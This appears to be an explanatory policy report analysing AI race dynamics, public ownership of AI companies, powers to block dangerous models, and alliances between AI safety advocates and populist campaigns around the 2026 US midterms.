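*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the race that worries Dickens. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.9, its AI has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

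Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, these two effects balance at:

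Safety = μ ÷ (e × number of teams)

If the result is above 1, every team chooses total safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest.

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows anyone's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
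| Every team knows everyone's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. The danger grows when teams know each other's abilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. A single public fund that owned half of every company would be a step towards a merger. But if its directors told one company about another's technical progress, they could make the race more dangerous.

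### A simplified case with two companies

The next example is simpler than the published model because it takes the odds of winning as given. Two companies each choose a safety level of 0.9 and win half the time. Each can expect:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.9 − 0.45e

If one company cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 0.6, and it can expect:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.84 − 0.36e

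The cut benefits a company only if e is more than two thirds. It raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 16%, or to 20% if the other company does the same. If both companies make the cut and e is 1, each expects 0.40 instead of 0.45, so the race leaves both worse off.

Whether a public stake lowers e depends on what the owners care about. A founder might value safe, successful AI at 1 even if a rival built it, and gain another 3 in profit from winning. Such a founder would lose 3 of a possible 4 if a rival won, so e is 0.75 and the founder does better by cutting safety. If a public fund takes half the profit, the founder would lose only 1.5 of a possible 2.5, so e falls to 0.6 and staying careful becomes the better choice. A 50% cash tax on the profit would have the same effect.

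Neither would change the behaviour of an owner who cares only about profit. That owner gets nothing from a rival's success, so e is 1 whether the prize is 3 or 1.5. The fund halves both what the owner could gain by winning and what the owner could lose in a disaster.

Common ownership works better on such people because it pays the loser part of the winner's profit. A fund with equal stakes in both companies earns the same whichever one wins, so its e is 0, and a safety cut at either company would lower its expected result from 0.9 to 0.84. Private owners could also swap shares. If the owners of each company held a quarter of the other, the losers would receive a third as much as the winners, and e would be exactly two thirds. Any larger swap would remove the reason to cut safety. Some shared ownership already exists. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google, which builds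 competing models, owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If Google's owners cared only about profit, that stake would lower their e towards Anthropic from 1 to about 0.87, which is still too high to remove the reason to cut.

The American Action Forum and a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026), count weaker competition as a drawback. Weaker competition might well make the race safer but leave customers with less choice. Sanders's bill would limit both effects by banning the coordination of rival companies.

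### States, status and distrust

The model and the simplified case offer little insight into a race between countries. A fund that owned half of each of two American companies would have no stake in which of them won, but a large stake in whether a Chinese company beat both. Dickens noted that public ownership gives the government more reason to race, though he thinks governments respond to incentives less than companies do. Slowing a race between countries would take an international agreement, such as Plan A's limits on AI and robots.

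Some founders also want to be first for the status. In the model that desire is part of e, but a fund can't redistribute the fame of having built the first superintelligence. For such a founder, taking half the profit would reduce e by less than in the example.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team correctly predicts how careful the others will be. In the simplified case, suppose a company believes that its rival has already cut safety to 0.8. It expects 0.84 − 0.48e if it stays at 0.9, and 0.80 − 0.40e if it matches the cut, so matching is the better choice whenever e is above one half. At an e of 0.6, the level the public fund achieved above, two companies will both stay careful if they trust each other but both cut safety if they don't. Public directors could help by confirming that each company was taking the precautions it claimed. Sharing that information would be useful,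 though sharing news of technical progress could be harmful.

### A government that profits from AI

Sanders and Schneier worry that owning shares in AI companies would make the government think like a private investor. They expect it would remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it is unsuitable. Jacobine calls this argument "very weak", because the economy already depends on AI companies and because oil funds haven't stopped Norway or the Gulf states from taking the shift to clean energy seriously. Sanders and Schneier draw the opposite lesson from Norway, but neither side shows what Norway would have done without its fund.

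Jacobine is right that the government already has a financial interest in AI. Ordinary federal taxes can take up to about $40 of every $100 in profit. If a public fund owned half the shares and the company paid out everything it earned, the public would get $21 in corporate tax, $39.50 in dividends and up to $9.40 in tax on the private owners' half, or about $70 in all. A safety rule that cost AI companies $10 billion in profit would cost the public up to $7 billion, compared with up to $4 billion under ordinary taxes alone. Public ownership would strengthen the government's existing motive to relax its rules.

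Jacobine also doubts that a pause would hurt the companies financially, since they lose money because of the cost of training ever larger models. That could be true of their accounts for a year or two if they all stopped together, but share prices depend on the profits investors expect from future models. If a pause halved the value of a $7 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year, each American's payment would fall from $1,029 to about $515.

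Voters might therefore turn against a pause. Dickens at first shared Hamilton Nolan's worry that payments would win people over to AI, but then guessed that most people would still dislike it. He suggested comparing the views of people with and without retirement accounts, since these accounts almost always include some AI shares. He noted that the comparison would be hard to interpret, because wealth and job security also affect views of AI. Jacobine thought payments might even help, because people who were less afraid of corporate domination would pay more attention to other dangers. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle the question.

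### Governments that own what they regulate

Tobacco is a useful comparison because many governments have owned cigarette companies while being responsible for public health. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Ethiopia signed it in 2004 but took about a decade to ratify it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists state ownership of the country's only tobacco producer among the reasons for the delay, along with a lack of political commitment. Officials had long defended the company as a source of taxes and jobs.

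State ownership delayed Ethiopia's ratification of the treaty but didn't prevent it. The government ratified before selling its stake for $1 billion in 2017. It may have sold to honour the treaty, but *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* notes that it was also short of money and facing an uprising. In Vietnam, where the state owned most of the industry, *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) identifies the ministries of health, finance, and trade and industry as the key players. Only the first has health as its main concern. These cases show how the conflict of interest arises, but not how much faster either country would have acted if private companies had owned the industry.

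A better test compares many public and private facilities under the same law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) does this for US rules on clean air and safe drinking water. It covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones.

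Regulators were also more lenient with public offenders. According to a London School of Economics (LSE) article on the study, they were 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that had broken the air rules than private ones, though only 1% less likely to impose any punitive sanction. Konisky and Teodoro attribute this leniency to the political risk a regulator takes in penalising a fellow agency, and to the political means a public body has to resist.

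Other evidence points the opposite way. Earnhart and Jacobson studied wastewater treatment facilities in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. In most of their results, government-owned facilities responded more strongly to regulators than private ones did, and government-owned facilities not run by cities also had fewer violations. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that managers of public facilities may have nonfinancial motives for protecting the environment.

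Public ownership therefore seems to weaken regulation only moderately, and only in some settings. A half-private AI company would differ from a city waterworks because its private owners would still press for profit. Fines would also work less well, since the public would bear half the cost through its shares. A moderate weakening of regulation could matter more for AI than for air pollution if a single failure could be catastrophic.

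### Control of AI and the army

The most serious objection is that a government might want to abuse its power. Amodei fears that drone armies, like the automated police that Kulveit and colleagues describe, could obey unlawful orders, and that AI could work out the private details of every citizen's life from public information. He wants the law to give courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, authority over autonomous weapons.

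Governments can buy such systems without owning the companies that make them, so these dangers exist either way. But a private company can refuse to help, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted it to change its product. If the government had chosen half of Anthropic's directors, it could have pressed for the change through them. Jacobine worries most about a public fund that the president influences more than Congress does, because such a fund could concentrate power in a small group and lose most of its benefits. Sanders's bill would limit the president's power to dismiss the fund's commissioners, though their terms could all end at once.

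Keeping the current ownership would also leave a few people in charge of the companies. A public stake is safer than private control only if the people who vote the public's shares face more effective checks than the founders do.

### Anthropic's shares and votes

Shares often don't bring control, though both the hopes and the fears about public stakes assume they do. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it created five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes, and the table covers the four most relevant here.

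| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

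Zinner explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The trustees choose their own successors. According to the filing, holders of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". A government could buy every Class A share on the market and still be outvoted if most of the founders voted together.

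Anthropic gave its Public Benefit Fund a 5% stake in the form of 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November, but they gave the fund no say in how Anthropic builds AI. A government that accepted a similar gift would have money at risk, and therefore a conflict of interest, without gaining any control.

Sanders's bill would avoid this by giving the Treasury half of every class of shares. Applied literally to Anthropic, the bill would create a second Class F share, and the Treasury and the founders would each hold 25.05% of the general vote through that class. With half the Class A votes as well, the Treasury would have exactly 50% of the general vote. It would also get a second Class T share and could block the trust's choice of directors. That would make Anthropic safer only if the commissioners were more cautious than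 the trustees.

A public body could hold a share that carries votes but no claim on profits, like the founders' share and the trust's share at Anthropic, while the government collected money through taxes. President Trump already has special powers over U.S. Steel through a "golden share" in the company. A voting share with no claim on profits would remove the public's direct interest in dividends and share prices, though the government would still want the tax revenue and could still abuse the votes.

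### Blocking a model without owning the company

Regulators can have power over an AI model without owning shares in the company that provides it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

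The most detailed proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan support. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, crimes by AI or loss of control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The House sent the bill to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

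Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, sets a similar threshold for harm, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports. But to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not require it to consider the harm from allowing the model. In June, Amodei had written that the government should have the power to block unsafe models. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

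Two further proposals are in the Senate. S. 2938 (text on congress.wiki) would ban the release of an advanced system unless its developer had met the bill's requirements, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a power to block unsafe models but had not yet published any text.

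| Source of power | What it could stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Access to the EU market | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminently dangerous model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Half the voting shares, under Sanders's bill | Anything that needs majority approval from the board or shareholders | Public directors and the fund's commissioners |

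Regulation is a more direct way than public ownership to stop a particular dangerous model. It covers companies in which the public has no stake, and a court can check whether a regulator's order is justified. Even half the shareholder votes might not let the public block a release, because shareholders don't normally vote on product releases. Half the directors could block one only if managers needed the board's approval.

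Owning shares would be more useful for decisions that no regulator can block. Public directors could argue for more safety staff or a slower training schedule long before anyone could prove an imminent catastrophe. They would also hear about plans early, though a law can provide some of that access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to show independent inspectors unredacted records at any time, and the inspectors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

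Congress would have to take care that the FRONTIER Act and Sanders's bill didn't conflict if it wanted to pass both. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could then argue that directors chosen by a federal commission under Sanders's bill may not vote to stop a release for that reason.

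## Whether safety advocates should campaign for redistribution

Any law that blocks dangerous models needs votes in Congress, and safety advocates disagree about how to win them. Some want to join the campaigns about jobs, inequality and data centres, which attract far more people than AI safety does. Others fear that these larger groups would give up the rules meant to prevent catastrophe as soon as a deal required it. A March 2026 bill combined all of these causes.

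### A halt to building data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including any already under construction. It covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or the equipment to supply a single rack of servers with 20 kilowatts, which could include large computing centres that do no AI work.

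Companies could keep running their existing data centres and training new models in them. The bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as upgrading. If that doesn't count, companies could keep adding computing power inside the same buildings.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met conditions on three subjects and expressly ended it.

| Subject | What the new laws would have to ensure |
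|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Shared gains | Policies prevent job losses from AI, and Americans share in the wealth of AI companies |
| New data centres | They don't raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, they get no subsidies, they create union jobs, and local communities can reject them |

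The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to stop AI development from moving abroad. At first the ban would probably apply to almost every country.

No court or agency would judge whether the new laws met the conditions. A later Congress could also override the conditions, for example by protecting electricity customers and then ending the halt without meeting the rest. The safety condition would therefore matter only as long as enough members of Congress insisted on it.

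### How the sponsors argued for it

In February, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of their research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. At a press conference in March, Sanders said that AI would affect jobs, democracy, privacy and "even our very survival as human beings", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

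Ocasio-Cortez made a different case in the joint announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). She talked about surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. She referred to "existential harm", but apparently meant these problems and not human extinction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* asks whether safety will stay on the populist left's agenda if she succeeds Sanders as its leader.

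Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors. The March announcement had listed "the future of humanity" among the things the bill would protect. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", but the bill itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept it. The safety condition therefore stayed in the bill but became much less visible in the summary, which more people would read. Some press coverage had left it out from the start. The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) opened by describing safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment.

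Critics found the bill vague. Transformer complains that it never defines "safe" or "effective" and ignores the question of how to reach an international treaty, and quotes Nat Purser calling it a "progressive policy grab bag". The safety condition should also worry safety advocates because it requires approval only before release, which would let a company train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use.

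Exact definitions matter less in a bill that nobody expects to pass, and one forecaster gave this bill a "less than zero" chance. Understanding AI suggests that the bill could still bring different groups together. Opponents of local data centres would immediately get the halt they want, while unions and safety advocates would gain leverage over the laws needed to lift it. But these groups would still have to agree on what those laws should require, and the bill leaves most of that argument for later.

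### Numbers and a common cause

AI safety protests still draw small crowds. About 200 people came to Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier American AI safety protests had drawn about 25. By comparison, hundreds of people went to a planning meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred of them spoke, the meeting ran past two in the morning, and the developer later withdrew. Local opposition helped to stop more than 25 data centre projects across the country in 2025.

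Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with groups that have power of their own. He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what those laws contain.

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to reach people by "side roads". He would first approach parents who worry about their children's chatbots and people who live near new data centres, and talk to them about superintelligence later. He thinks most people already dislike where AI is going and need to believe that they can change it.

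McCoy also calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody, and he thinks existential risk (the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control) comes from the same people. This argument is strongest for gradual disempowerment, because people would lose much of their influence by losing their jobs. It is weaker for a sudden loss of control, since a publicly owned company that shared all its profits could still build a system that nobody could stop.

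The two sides of a joint campaign might want different things once they had weakened the AI companies. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, populist campaigners believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. But many safety advocates think superintelligence would be dangerous whoever controlled it.

### What larger allies might trade away

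The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement for AI safety. He points out that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more supporters than groups focused on catastrophic risk, so any compromise is likely to come at the expense of safety advocates.

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100 and has 60: 35 from members who care most about jobs, 20 from members who care most about electricity bills, and 5 from members who care most about catastrophic risk. AI companies offer to stop fighting the bill if it drops the safety rules. The other 55 members can accept and still pass it. If the jobs and electricity groups had only 48 votes between them, they would need the five, who could insist on keeping the rules. Leicht's warning therefore applies most to a coalition with votes to spare. However, a very small group has little to trade away, since five members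 could not pass anything alone.

Leicht also worries that a clumsy mass movement could damage what he thinks are safety advocates' best assets: the respect their experts enjoy and the public's broad, if vague, support for regulation. The campaigns against data centres illustrate the risk to credibility. Almost two thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water, but Understanding AI notes that data centres use little of it compared with factories or farms. Experts who joined such a campaign would have to contradict their allies or keep quiet about a claim they think is wrong.

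Advocates can also lose credibility through violent language, as Sherman's own career shows. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. He later said he regretted the language.

Quiet persuasion has had some success. In Britain, a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI talked to parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them to back AI safety measures publicly. But Britain still has no dedicated AI law, which supports McCoy's view that politicians' sympathy is not enough. Leicht accepts that his approach leaves a wide gap between insiders and everyone else, and told Transformer, "I don't have a solution to it".

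### Distrust on both sides

Many on the left doubt that safety advocates oppose the AI companies. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused them of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to pausing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, partly agrees. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he says there is a real risk that many safety advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

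Campaign money makes the suspicion worse. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the main network of safety-minded super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Public First supported Scott Wiener, who wrote a well-known California safety bill, in his race for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener won the seat in November. The network does want binding rules for companies like Anthropic, but a progressive whose candidate lost to one backed by Anthropic's money has an understandable reason to distrust it.

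Some people on the left also regard talk of extinction as advertising for the industry, because it makes AI sound powerful. Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Safety advocates can feel uncomfortable too. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a joint protest in Britain in February and wrote that it felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

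Cooperation has been easier on general principles. Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck all endorsed a declaration that calls for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it too. They could all support it without agreeing on a tax rate or on who should test AI models.

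### What moves people to act

Three studies examined which dangers from AI people care about most. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a randomised trial in which people read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compared messages on different themes. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, polled people about their concerns.

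| Study | People | Strongest theme | Weakest theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab trial | 3,467 British adults | Environmental harm | Human extinction |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | 1,063 respondents | Jobs and children | Existential risk |
| Seismic poll | More than 10,000 in five countries | AI replacing human relationships | Existential risk |

Extinction or existential risk came last in all three, which supports Sherman's preference for side roads. Their results on jobs differ. Job loss was the second-biggest concern in Seismic's poll and one of the two best themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. But it scored only 58 on Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act, where environmental harm scored 100 and extinction 14. One explanation is that people can worry about losing their jobs without seeing what to do about it, whereas they can object to a particular data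 centre at a particular meeting.

The top theme scored exactly 100 on the index, so the scores are probably relative, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned eight groups in each country for its experiments. If the published trial kept that design, each group had about 430 people, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

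People also often say in surveys that they would act, for example by writing to a politician, and then never do. The trial measured one real action by offering a petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. This shows that they would take an easy step straight after reading about the subject, but not that they would go to a planning meeting, change their vote or still care a month later. The participants had also already agreed to read the material, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention first.

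The hardest question for a joint campaign is whether people who join because of a data centre will later support rules on superintelligence. These studies compared the themes with one another, so they can't show whether that happens. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States are slightly more relevant. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Safety advocates who talk about extinction therefore probably don't damage their allies' causes. It remains unclear whether talking about jobs and electricity bills helps AI safety.

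### The November 2026 midterms

Candidates who attacked data centres did well in November. According to *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026), Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio from Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races.

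The groups that spent money on AI policy had very different results, which Gage collected.

| Group | Main supporters | What it wants | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for leading AI developers | Its four Democrats won, and four of its five Republicans lost |
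| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less power for AI companies | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Supporters of regulation quickly celebrated the results. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, said "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*).

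The results are weak evidence that AI decided these races, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Public First supported Democrats and Republicans for the same reason, but only the Democrats reliably won. Gage counts eleven defeats among the two populist groups' targets, but this counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the next day had favoured faster AI adoption. Judging whether that position hurt them would require knowing how often similar Republicans with more sceptical records lost.

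*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena survey named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. These figures can both be right, since a voter can have several major concerns but only one most important issue. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that more people in the exit poll chose corruption, the cost of living and other issues than AI or data centres.

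Local ballot measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centres. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of the 41 measures, across ten states. These votes show strong opposition to nearby construction, but they don't show support for testing AI models or sharing the industry's profits.

### Whether the safety demands survived

Congress does not appear to have passed any law that combines these causes, so nobody knows whether the safety rules in a joint bill would survive final negotiations. The moratorium bill kept its safety condition but, like Sanders's bill for public ownership, will lapse in January. Sanders has since given safety more weight by planning a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

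Other progressives have not clearly followed him. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe a progressive agenda of moratoriums, worker protections and taxes, and a separate group of Democrats who support the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits of the most advanced models. One party insider told them that there was no plan.

Even without safety rules, the campaigns against data centres could make AI safer by slowing the growth of computing power. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. But a local ban can simply move construction elsewhere. After residents of Matthews, North Carolina, defeated one project, the developer proposed a similar one a hundred miles away. A national halt would prevent such moves within the United States, though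 companies could still build abroad unless the bill's export ban stopped them.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a safety law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. He thinks Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so Democrats would still need four Republicans and President Trump's signature.

One reason to keep AI safety bills separate from a halt on data-centre construction is that a combined bill could lose Republicans who would support testing alone. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found the two parties close together on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centres. Leicht adds in *AI & Jobs* that turning against AI would endanger the Republicans' alliance with technology investors.

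Safety advocates and unions can work together while pursuing separate bills. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had recently gone on strike partly over AI, endorsed Wiener's California safety bill, which others had written, before the governor vetoed it. Safety advocates could likewise support unions' demands on jobs while asking Congress to vote on model testing separately.
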